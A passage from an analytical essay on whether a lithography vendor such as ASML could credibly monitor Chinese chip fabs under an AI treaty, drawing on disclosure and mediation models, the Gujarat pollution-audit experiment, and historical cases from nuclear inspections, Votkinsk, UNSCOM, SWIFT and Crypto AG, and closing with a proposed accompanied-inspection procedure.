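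Gaps in the logs can also have innocent causes, which weakens the inference that something is being hidden. A machine may have been disconnected, or Chinese officials may have blocked the export of its log. If the body assumes the worst in such cases, it punishes a vendor or a fab that has hidden nothing, but a vendor with something to hide will make excuses if the body accepts them.

To assume the worst about an omission, the reader also has to know the vendor's motive. Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell, so he reads every omission as bad news about the product. Reader A would assume that a missing log showed a violation and that the vendor was withholding it to protect its customer. Reader B might assume that the log would have cleared the fab and that the vendor was withholding it to help Washington. Scepticism that forces disclosure from a vendor with one known motive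 could make these two readers disagree more.

In a variant of the model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. A treaty body with time to examine only 20 of 300 machine logs should therefore choose the 20 itself.

### A mediator who takes sides

Kydd argues that an impartial mediator is useless for one common task, although many diplomats and scholars hold that mediators must be impartial. In his model, one state is content with the current division of a disputed good but does not know whether its opponent would rather fight than accept it. A mediator with some private information about the opponent's resolve advises the contented state, which then decides how much to concede.

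If the mediator says that the opponent will fight, the state offers more and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war therefore wants to say this whether or not it is true, so the state ignores her. A mediator who shares some of the state's wish to keep what it has would tell it when a concession was unnecessary, so the state can believe her when she says one is needed. A mediator who is too biased also isn't credible, because she would encourage the state to stand firm even when it should give way. With the numbers Kydd uses for his diagrams, the mediator is honest if she cares about the division between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the state she is advising does.

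Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and the Argentines did not believe the warning, though it was true. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, that NATO might invade, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia's sympathy for Serbia, though he cites another scholar who doubts that Russia was still on Milošević's side or that the threat of invasion mattered much. The two cases are consistent with the mechanism but differ in too many ways to prove it.

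An organisation whose main aim was to keep an AI treaty alive would have a reason to report that all was well, just as the peace-loving mediator has a reason to urge concessions. Washington could therefore discount the organisation's reassurances, even if it had no commercial stake and no government could give it orders. Washington would more readily believe an all-clear from a monitor that shared its fear of Chinese cheating. Beijing, in turn, would more readily believe a warning from a monitor that wished Chinese fabs well. If Aishengna, the Chinese state-owned lithography maker, warned that a Chinese fab was overproducing, Beijing would probably give that more weight than the same warning from ASML.

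But mediators in this model advise one party at a time, while a treaty monitor has to convince both. Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), considers a closer case, in which mediators try to persuade two parties to trust each other. It finds that a mediator is ineffective if biased towards one side or interested only in promoting cooperation. To be effective in a single encounter, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not stand to lose too much from conflict. A company that wants customers on both sides might count as moderate, but ASML also stands to lose a lot from conflict between them.

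### Which model fits a vendor

Whether a vendor can be believed depends on what it is reporting. Milgrom's model fits a machine's serial number, location and exposure count, provided that the treaty body can authenticate the record and knows that it should exist. Cheap talk better describes an engineer's opinion that a stoppage looked suspicious, or ASML's estimate of how many good chips a fab could produce with older tools. ASML's 2026 statements about EUV machines included both kinds of claim. Outsiders could check much of the fleet count, but not the assurance that the company had sent China no specially designed parts.

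Many reports would fall between these cases, because a vendor could falsify them, but not without difficulty and risk. It might have to alter records in several databases, involve engineers who could expose the falsification, and risk a fine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines this intermediate case.

In that paper's model, the sender nearly always exaggerates, and the receiver can recover more of the truth as lying becomes more costly. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) lets a sender combine cheap talk, which costs nothing to falsify, with a second message that is costly to falsify, much as a vendor might submit both an engineer's commentary and a machine log. As the cost of falsifying the second message falls towards zero, the outcome approaches that of cheap talk alone, so a log that the vendor could easily edit would add little to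 its word.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on monitors with a stake comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

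The system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

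The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
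- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old rules. For particulates, one of the main air pollutants, the auditors of those plants had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

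Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

A report of compliance was several times as informative under the new rules as under the old ones, although the auditors belonged to the same profession and measured the same kinds of plant. At plants under the old rules, about 44% of readings were really above the limit. If we assume for simplicity that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a report of compliance lowered the chance of a violation only to 34%. Under the new rules, it lowered the chance from 38.5% to about 8%.

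The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many stayed above it. Better information changed behaviour where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator responded to high readings. It warned plants of closure or had their power cut off in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

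The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have begun to collude.

### Who pays and who comes back

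Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied a larger and more international set of audits, using one big auditing company's records of 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The inspectors checked for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and other breaches of the codes of conduct that Western brands impose on their suppliers. They found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

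Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They reported 4% fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain these results. But nobody repeated the inspections, so the researchers could not tell directly whether auditors had missed violations or there were fewer to find.

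The effect of payment is far smaller than the change in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories the company would audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit could not easily choose a lenient auditor. The Gujarat plants could do so until the experiment took away that choice. The experiment also added back-checks and better pay for auditors. The comparison suggests that who selects and checks the auditor may matter more than who pays, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

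The finding on returning auditors matters for vendors because their engineers may service the same fab for years. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors grow friendly with managers and look mainly for the problems they already know. They recommend rotation, but a vendor that rotated its engineers would lose some expertise, since an engineer who knows a machine's history is better at noticing changes. Audit teams also reported more violations when they were better trained, about 0.14 more for each extra course their best-trained member had taken. Surprise visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

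Short and colleagues review earlier research which found that auditors were more lenient when they could sell other services to the firms they inspected. A vendor is an extreme case, because its sales to a fab would be far larger than any fee for monitoring it. Duflo and colleagues describe similar evidence from credit ratings. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Another found that within a single agency, the team that monitored ratings after issue was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. This last finding modestly supports separating a vendor's treaty reporting from its sales department.

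### Where the models and the studies agree

The models and the field studies both imply that a monitor with a stake can still report honestly if someone can check its reports. The back-checks in Gujarat brought the auditors closer to Milgrom's salesman, who cannot get away with a falsehood. Without back-checks, the audits looked more like cheap talk. The auditors gave precise figures, but most meant little more than "below the limit", and the regulator had learned to disregard them.

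A treaty body could copy some of the Gujarat rules more easily than others. It could repeat a random share of the vendor's readings and pay more for accurate ones. It could not assign vendors at random, because only ASML can service an EUV machine and Nikon's engineers do not maintain ASML's DUV machines. It could pay for monitoring from a central fund, but the vendor would still earn about €9 billion a year from Chinese customers, whereas a Gujarat auditor who reported honestly under the new rules gave up, at most, some future business from one plant.

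### What studies of firms cannot show about states

In all of these studies, the monitors were tempted to be lenient. Nobody was paying the Gujarat auditors to accuse a clean plant, so the experiment provides no estimate of how often a monitor under pressure to accuse would raise false alarms, which is the number that matters most to Reader B. The studies also measured only whether reports were accurate, so they would not have detected an auditor who filed accurate reports but secretly passed copies to a competitor.

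The auditors also worked under a state that had power over everyone involved. The regulator could cut off a plant's electricity or take away an auditor's certificate, and neither could retaliate in kind. An AI treaty body would have no such power over the United States or China. Either government could threaten the vendor, the United States through export licences and China through market access, and a central fund would not remove those threats.

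A vendor's reliability would also be harder to measure because there would be fewer cases. The Gujarat study had thousands of readings, a large share of them above the limit, so the researchers could measure error rates well. A treaty might cover a few dozen advanced fabs, few of them cheating. If three fabs broke the rules in ten years and the vendor reported two, nobody could say with much confidence whether it would report the next one.

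A treaty body could create more evidence by planting violations. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes the conditions at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. A cooperating fab could run a batch of undeclared wafers with the body's knowledge but not the vendor's. Repeating such tests over several years and in several countries would give Reader A an estimate of how often the vendor misses or hides a violation. The vendor's visits to fabs that the body had already checked thoroughly would give Reader B an estimate of how often it raises false alarms.

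Both estimates would describe ordinary years. Commercial pressure on an auditor is fairly constant, so random checks can catch its effects. A government, however, may leave a vendor alone for a decade and then demand one particular report during a crisis. The vendor's earlier record would be a poor guide to how it would respond, and a back-check would help only if the treaty body could still get into the fab.

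## Past cases of firms and supplier states watching rivals

History is a better guide than audits of ordinary companies, which reveal little about what happens when a government wants something from a monitor. Since the 1950s, governments have several times relied on a supplier, contractor or company to watch another country, or have secretly used one to do so.

### American inspectors at American reactors

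Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, the United States supplied reactors and uranium to other countries on condition that they did not use them for weapons. Inspectors from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) checked that the countries kept this promise. The inspectors worked under American law, and their right to inspect came from an agreement between the United States and each buyer. From 1956, the agreements for larger projects gave them the right of access "at all times and to all places and data" needed to account for the material.

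The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of US congressional hearings, includes a description by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of a typical inspection. Before leaving Washington, the inspectors compared the buyer's reports with the AEC's records of what it had shipped. The American embassy usually gave the host about three weeks' notice. At the reactor, the inspectors counted the fuel elements, compared serial numbers with the shipping papers, and measured the uranium in some elements with a gamma-ray detector. They took samples of loose material home for analysis. When the buyer sent its spent fuel to the United States or an approved plant elsewhere for reprocessing, a full analysis showed whether anything was missing.

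A lithography vendor has similar sales records, but finished wafers never come back to it, so it has no equivalent of spent-fuel analysis.

The AEC's staff thought records worked best when material crossed a border, because two governments then kept separate accounts that inspectors could compare. If the material stayed in one country, that country's government could falsify all the records. ASML's record of delivering a machine to Shanghai is a cross-border record. A count of the wafers the machine has exposed since then is closer to a domestic one, unless someone from outside the fab reads the counter. The staff also gave little weight to a reactor's own instruments, because the operator could make them read wrongly, and reported that tamper-proof ones were hard to build.

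The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over these inspections. The United States, Japan and the agency signed the first transfer agreement in September 1963. By April 1965 the United States had concluded such agreements for 12 countries.

### Why the United States gave up its inspections

American officials had always meant their own inspections to be temporary. Their agreements had provided since 1956 for talks about handing them over to the IAEA, but the agency had no inspection system until 1961. By then other countries were beginning to export reactors. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the committee that no single nation could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and that every supplier had to demand credible checks. His staff saw "competition among suppliers in safeguards" as a major threat, because a supplier could win orders by inspecting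 less. Chip-tool vendors would face the same problem if ASML reported on its customers and Aishengna, its new Chinese competitor, did not.

Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the hearings, gave a more political reason in a speech that June. He said that inspecting other countries had put the United States "somewhat in the role of a policeman", and that an international agency could do the job with less harm to national pride.

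The United States also gave up information. When a congressman asked whether it would receive a complete report on the agency's inspections in Israel, Charles Thomas of the State Department answered that this was not the intention. The United States would see only what the agency's board needed to see, because many member states had worried about commercial espionage by inspectors. The limit applied to routine reports, and the agency would still tell the board about a violation in detail.

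An AI treaty could ask the home states of chip-tool vendors for a similar concession, but it would be harder to carry out. AEC inspectors stopped collecting data when the IAEA replaced them, while ASML would still need data from the same machines to repair them.

### Why the buyers accepted the change

According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, all the buyers with American agreements except Japan at first objected strenuously to the change. They knew the American inspectors and were on friendly terms with them, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile state. The Israeli press reported a fear that unfriendly IAEA officials would propose one unacceptable inspector after another, to embarrass Israel by making it refuse them.

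India was willing to let Americans inspect the large power station that the United States was to help build at Tarapur, north of Bombay, but it resisted inspection by the IAEA. Gore thought some countries saw the agency's inspections as a mark of second-class status, since the leading nuclear powers were largely exempt. American negotiators considered a compromise in which India would merely promise to consider IAEA inspection later. The congressional committee refused to support the project on those terms, and India accepted IAEA inspection. Israel received only short extensions of its agreement until it accepted it too.

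The United States could insist on the change because many of the agreements were about to expire and the buyers still needed its fuel. It also made the change easier to accept by opening four of its own reactors to the IAEA, and later the much larger Yankee plant in Massachusetts, where an Argentine inspector once arrived alone and unannounced. Buyers also gained a say over which inspectors the agency sent.

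Most buyers trusted the United States, the supplier that inspected its own exports, more than they trusted the IAEA, so distrust of the supplier does not explain why the IAEA took over inspections. But these buyers were friends of the United States, or at least on working terms with it, so their preference is weak evidence of how China would regard a vendor under American pressure.

Indonesia came closer to testing supplier inspections when relations were strained. In January 1965 an American inspector visited its small research reactor, was well received and accounted for all the uranium. By April relations between the two countries were so poor that Gore asked what would happen to the agreement if relations broke down altogether. Seaborg could say only that "the highest councils in Government" were studying the question.

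### How a rival came to support the inspections

The Soviet Union opposed IAEA inspections for years. One reason was a 1958 deal in which the United States let Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, inspect its own members. As Fischer explains, this denied Moscow any view of the nuclear industry in West Germany, the country it distrusted most. Moscow therefore had no reason to help build up the IAEA.

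In 1963 the Soviet government switched to supporting the inspections. Fischer attributes this mainly to its fear of a West German bomb, though relations with Washington had also improved and Moscow regretted having helped China's nuclear programme. Roehrlich (2018), in *Negotiating Verification*, quotes the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, who recalled that his country became "more Catholic than the Pope" about inspections. The agency was no less Western than before, but Moscow had come to see that it could use the agency to watch a country it feared. Beijing might likewise care less about who inspected Chinese fabs if the same system let it see chip production in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

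The IAEA later had failures of its own. Roehrlich describes a 1970 warning that inspectors tend to become too cooperative with the industries they inspect, but the agency did not introduce a policy of rotating inspectors until the 1980s. The warning fits the later finding that factory auditors report fewer violations on a return visit. A bigger failure came from concentrating on sites that governments had declared. Baker recounts how Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. AI treaty inspectors who relied on vendors' records could similarly miss machines that the vendors had never sold or serviced.

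### Hughes employees at a Soviet missile plant

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A factory in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. It still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the SS-20 from outside. The treaty let the United States station up to 30 people at the factory gate to make sure that no SS-20s came out.

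Most of the monitors worked for a private company. According to the official American history of the inspections, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, military planners wanted to keep the new inspection agency small, and the work required people to live on site. In June 1988 Hughes Technical Services won a $1.8 million contract and supplied up to 23 of the 30 monitors. They included engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and cooks.

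The monitors watched the exits day and night, patrolled the fence and inspected railcars large enough to hold a missile. The Hughes staff ran and maintained the equipment, while a few American officers and treaty specialists led the team and dealt with Soviet officials. The monitors could not move freely through the factory, so they learned much less about how it worked than a service engineer learns about a fab.

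Nobody presented Hughes as neutral. Its parent company made missiles for the American armed forces. Colonel George Connell, a site commander, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that it was up to the Soviets to prove him wrong.

The Soviet Union could accept such monitors because it had its own in the United States. Soviet inspectors stood outside a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. The inspectors could check every vehicle that left, and they used a tape and a measuring rod on any cargo big enough to be a banned missile stage.

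Each government relied on its own monitors, so neither had to believe the other's. They took disagreements to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva. If one side treated the other's monitors badly, the other could do the same in return. According to Federation of American Scientists material from the same history, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet monitors in Utah.

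### The quarrel over the X-ray scanner

The most serious dispute at Votkinsk was over CargoScan, a machine that X-rayed missiles inside railcars. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and later its operating procedures. The machine was still not working in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. Opponents of arms control in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015). The two governments agreed on detailed procedures that December. In March 1990 they quarrelled again, and the Soviet side moved several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The governments settled the dispute through diplomacy, and the scanning went ahead.

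Baker counts the INF system among the strongest in nuclear arms control, and knows of no major violation that these systems missed. US monitors stayed at Votkinsk after INF inspections ended in 2001 because START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, also provided for them. Russian monitoring at another Utah plant ended in April 2001, leaving Russia with no such post in the United States, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency confirms. Russian officials came to resent the imbalance. When START expired in December 2009, the Americans left Votkinsk, and the treaty that followed did not bring them back.

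A similar arrangement for chips would replace the neutral vendor with monitors that each side posts at the other's fabs. A Western team in China could openly include people with a vendor's expertise. China would need its own monitors at leading fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose owners would fear for their trade secrets.

Hughes sold nothing to Votkinsk, so the Soviet Union could not threaten its income. ASML, by contrast, could lose its Chinese sales if China came to see its engineers as working for the United States.

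### UNSCOM and American intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM answered to the Council but borrowed most of its experts and equipment from governments. The IAEA had avoided borrowing inspectors by requiring, in 1961, that they be full-time employees of the agency.

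Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start and often seemed to know where they would go next. In February 1996 UNSCOM began listening to the Iraqi units that were hiding evidence, according to a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum. Inspectors brought in commercial radio scanners that the United States had supplied. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had used equipment installed by inspectors to monitor the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, on and off, for nearly three years.

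Those forces guarded both the weapons and Saddam, so the same recordings could help an inspector find documents or help an air force choose targets. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the United States gave the parts about disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials called the extra intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam. Vest and Madsen (1999) argue instead that the US government had taken control of UNSCOM's intelligence work by the spring of 1998, largely to gather information for future bombing.

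In March 1999, the Washington Post revealed a second operation. UNSCOM used radio equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. The American technicians who installed this equipment in 1996 had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. The newspaper's sources said UNSCOM had neither known of the operation nor benefited from it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises the Post's investigation.

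The evidence is stronger for the first operation than for the second. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had collected intelligence through equipment in Iraq, but the story of the hidden antennas rests on documents and unnamed officials. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman asked about the story acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether it had been hidden from UNSCOM. Butler had denied in January that UNSCOM facilitated spying. If the March report is right, he may have been sincere but mistaken about how UNSCOM's equipment was being used.

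China could take a treaty body's wafer counter apart before allowing it into a fab, but the camera link in Iraq was also a real monitoring device that did its declared job. ASML's managers might honestly promise that their diagnostic connection carried only maintenance data, without knowing that an intelligence service had tampered with it.

### What the spying did to access

Butler withdrew the inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq. Iraq did not expel them over the spying revelations, as the first detailed reports appeared weeks later. The media critics at FAIR have corrected newspapers that wrongly called the withdrawal an expulsion.

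Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. The revelations gave new support to Saddam's old complaint that the inspectors worked for the CIA, as Time observed in January 1999, and made it harder for other governments to demand that he readmit the same organisation. Vest and Madsen go further and say the revelations killed UNSCOM. But the bombing alone might have kept inspectors out that long, and Saddam had been obstructing them since 1991 for reasons of his own.

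In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from national intelligence services but refused to give them information in return. An AI treaty body would probably want such tips too, since IAEA inspectors use them to look for secret sites. A vendor could not easily adopt Blix's rule, because the governments that license its exports can demand some of its records.

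### SWIFT and the American subpoenas

Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that they own under Belgian law. The central banks of the largest Western economies and Japan oversee it. The messages contain names, account numbers and amounts. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept a full copy of them at each of two data centres, one in Virginia and one in the Netherlands.

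After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval, to obtain large batches of messages from SWIFT's Virginia centre. SWIFT complied without telling its customers. The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

SWIFT had tried to limit what the Americans could do. According to the New York Times, its executives had doubts about continuing in 2003, and senior American officials persuaded them to carry on by agreeing to tighter controls. The Treasury could search the messages only for terrorism investigations. An outside auditor reviewed the searches, and SWIFT's own representatives could watch them and stop any that looked improper. These were serious safeguards, but they could not reassure the banks and their customers, who did not know about them.

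Nobody accused SWIFT of supplying false data, but it lacked independence. The location of its second data centre, in the United States, affected that independence more than its Belgian headquarters did. Belgium's privacy commission concluded in 2006 that SWIFT had broken data protection law, but cleared it in 2008 after a longer inquiry. By then SWIFT had decided to open a centre in Switzerland, and from 2010 it no longer stored messages between European banks in the United States.

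The US Treasury therefore needed an agreement with the EU. The European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196 and accepted a revised one in July. Under the agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, must check that each American request is necessary and as narrow as possible. The Treasury may search the data only for terrorism cases, and an EU-appointed overseer in Washington can block searches.

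These checks were weak at first. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the written requests were too general for Europol to judge, and that American officials had given some details only orally. In 2013 documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had been accessing SWIFT's data by other means. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the European Commission found no proof that it had been breached and kept it in force.

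ASML could copy SWIFT's main fix by keeping its Chinese service data out of reach of its American subsidiaries. An AI treaty could adopt SWIFT's other safeguards, including the resident overseer, but SWIFT's customers got those protections only after nine years and a public scandal. Their governments were also American allies, with a parliament that could block the deal. Chinese fabs would have no parliament in Europe or America to defend them.

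### Cutting off the Iranian banks

SWIFT also became a means of enforcing sanctions. In early 2012 the US Senate was considering a bill to penalize the company and its directors if they kept serving certain Iranian banks. In March the EU prohibited this service, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 banks. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran.

When the United States restored its own sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU's blocking statute failed to protect SWIFT, as it failed to protect other European companies. SWIFT depended on American banks, and that November it suspended several Iranian banks. It said it did so for the stability and integrity of the global financial system, and did not mention American sanctions.

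A lithography vendor could follow the same course, from passing on information to withholding service, without anyone having planned it. Even the threat of losing service encourages customers to look for alternatives. Russia began to build its own messaging system after Western politicians talked in 2014 of cutting it off from SWIFT. China launched a payment system for the yuan in 2015, although it also wanted to promote the currency abroad. The Chinese system still relied heavily on SWIFT for messages.

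### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines that governments used to protect diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Their reports relied on the two services' internal histories. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

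More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines. American and German experts influenced the designs so that many models produced codes the two governments could break, while a few favoured customers received stronger versions. The weakened machines still encrypted messages, so a customer who tested one would see nothing obviously wrong. Most employees did not know who owned the company. By the CIA's account, about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read in the 1980s came from Crypto AG's machines.

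The cooperation began before the purchase. The founder, Boris Hagelin, had an informal understanding with American codebreakers in the 1950s about which countries would get his best machines, and from 1960 the CIA paid him to keep to it. An outside check of the company's ownership at that time would not have revealed this arrangement.

Some customers became suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the arrangement. After his release he told journalists about his suspicions, and several countries suspended their contracts. Iran resumed its purchases almost at once, according to the CIA's history. Continued purchases, like China's orders for ASML's machines, therefore don't prove that a customer trusts a vendor or that the vendor is trustworthy.

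The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had ties to the West. They were the two countries the United States most wanted to spy on, though Swiss neutrality did reassure many other governments. ASML is Dutch, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so China would be even less likely to see it as neutral.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993 and had later benefited from it. The Swiss government suspended general export licences for the successor firm, which soon laid off most of its staff. The scandal destroyed the business, but only after it had worked as its owners intended for nearly half a century.

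### How closely the cases fit a lithography vendor

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for a vendor. "Watched party" means the country or customer the monitor gathered data about.

| Case | Did the monitor supply what it watched? | Did it earn money from the watched party? | Had the watched party agreed to the monitoring? | Could the watched party monitor the other side? | Known use of the data for another purpose |
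|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American nuclear inspectors** | Yes | The inspectors did not, but American reactor makers did | Yes, as a condition of supply | No | None in these sources |
| **Hughes at Votkinsk** | No | No | Yes | Yes, at Magna | None in these sources |
| **UNSCOM** | No | No | Yes, after losing a war | No | Military and political intelligence |
| **SWIFT** | Yes | Yes | No, until the EU agreement of 2010 | No | Counter-terrorism searches of commercial data |
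| **Crypto AG** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Spying was the purpose |
| **ASML under an AI treaty** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if China joined | Only if the treaty covered fabs elsewhere | Not yet known |

SWIFT is the closest match to ASML. It was a private European company that had customers worldwide, held their commercial secrets, and was partly subject to American law. But SWIFT had no duty to judge whether its customers were behaving well. ASML might have to explain an unusual wafer count as well as report it, which would give it more opportunity to slant its account.

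The nuclear inspections resemble vendor monitoring in their methods and in the buyer's need for further supplies. The politics were much easier, though, because the United States was checking countries that wanted its help, and it could decide for itself when to hand over the inspections. ASML, by contrast, could not decide to exempt itself from American export controls.

Votkinsk is the best precedent for using private technicians as monitors, but it does not support calling them neutral. The Soviet Union had good reason to distrust the American monitors there. The arrangement still worked because the Soviets had equal monitoring rights in Utah and did not depend on what the Americans reported.

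Iraq could not refuse UNSCOM without prolonging the sanctions against it, whereas China would join an AI treaty by choice and could leave it. A spying scandal in a Chinese fab might therefore end the monitoring sooner than the one in Iraq did. Unlike Crypto AG, ASML is publicly traded, and there is no sign that an intelligence service controls it. But Hagelin still owned Crypto AG when he made his early deal with the Americans, and the denied allegation that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" describes a roughly similar deal.

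In three of the five cases, an intelligence service or a government ministry used the data for purposes that the watched party had not accepted. This is not an estimate of how often such monitoring fails, because the cases were chosen for their resemblance to vendor monitoring in some important way, not at random. Scandals attract journalists and parliamentary inquiries, so they are better documented than uneventful monitoring, such as a contractor counting railcars for years. On the other hand, the Crypto AG operation stayed largely secret for decades, and other companies may have made similar arrangements that nobody has discovered.

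## International inspectors accompanying vendor staff

In the cases that ended in scandal, the monitors spied out of sight of the people they were monitoring. Under this arrangement, an inspector from the treaty body would accompany the vendor's engineer into the fab, watch him work on the lithography machine and record a few agreed facts. The inspector could then assure Washington that the engineer had not hidden a high wafer count, and Beijing that he had not invented one.

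No treaty provides for such visits, so the procedure below is a proposal based mainly on the rules for nuclear, chemical and missile inspections. Its time limits are only suggestions.

### A visit step by step

When a fab in Shanghai reports a fault in an immersion DUV machine or books routine maintenance, ASML sends the treaty body a copy of the service order, listing the machine's serial number, the planned work and the date. The treaty body decides whether to attend and tells the fab a day before planned maintenance, or two hours before an urgent repair. Both periods come from nuclear inspections. According to Baker, the IAEA's older agreements require 24 hours' notice, while states that have also signed a stricter agreement, called an Additional Protocol, let inspectors in after two. Two hours' notice would be practical only if the inspectors lived near the main chipmaking cities.

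The treaty body then draws two inspectors by lot from a list that China has already accepted. At least one of them is familiar with the machine. They come from different countries, so anyone who bribed or recruited one would still have to get past the other.

At the gate, the fab's staff check the inspectors' papers and collect their phones. Escorts take the inspectors to the machine by an agreed route, and the fab may have covered other equipment along the way. The inspectors carry a printed form and no devices that can store data.

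The engineer does the repair as usual. Before and after it, he opens the screens that show the serial number, the total number of exposures, and the date of any reset or replacement of the computer that keeps the count. The inspectors can ask him to open a screen again and may watch the repair, but they may not see the fab's process settings or the mask, the plate that carries the chip's pattern.

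The inspectors copy the agreed figures onto the form. If they want a photograph of a screen, the fab's escort takes it, keeps one print and gives them the other, much as Soviet and American escorts did for each other's missile inspectors.

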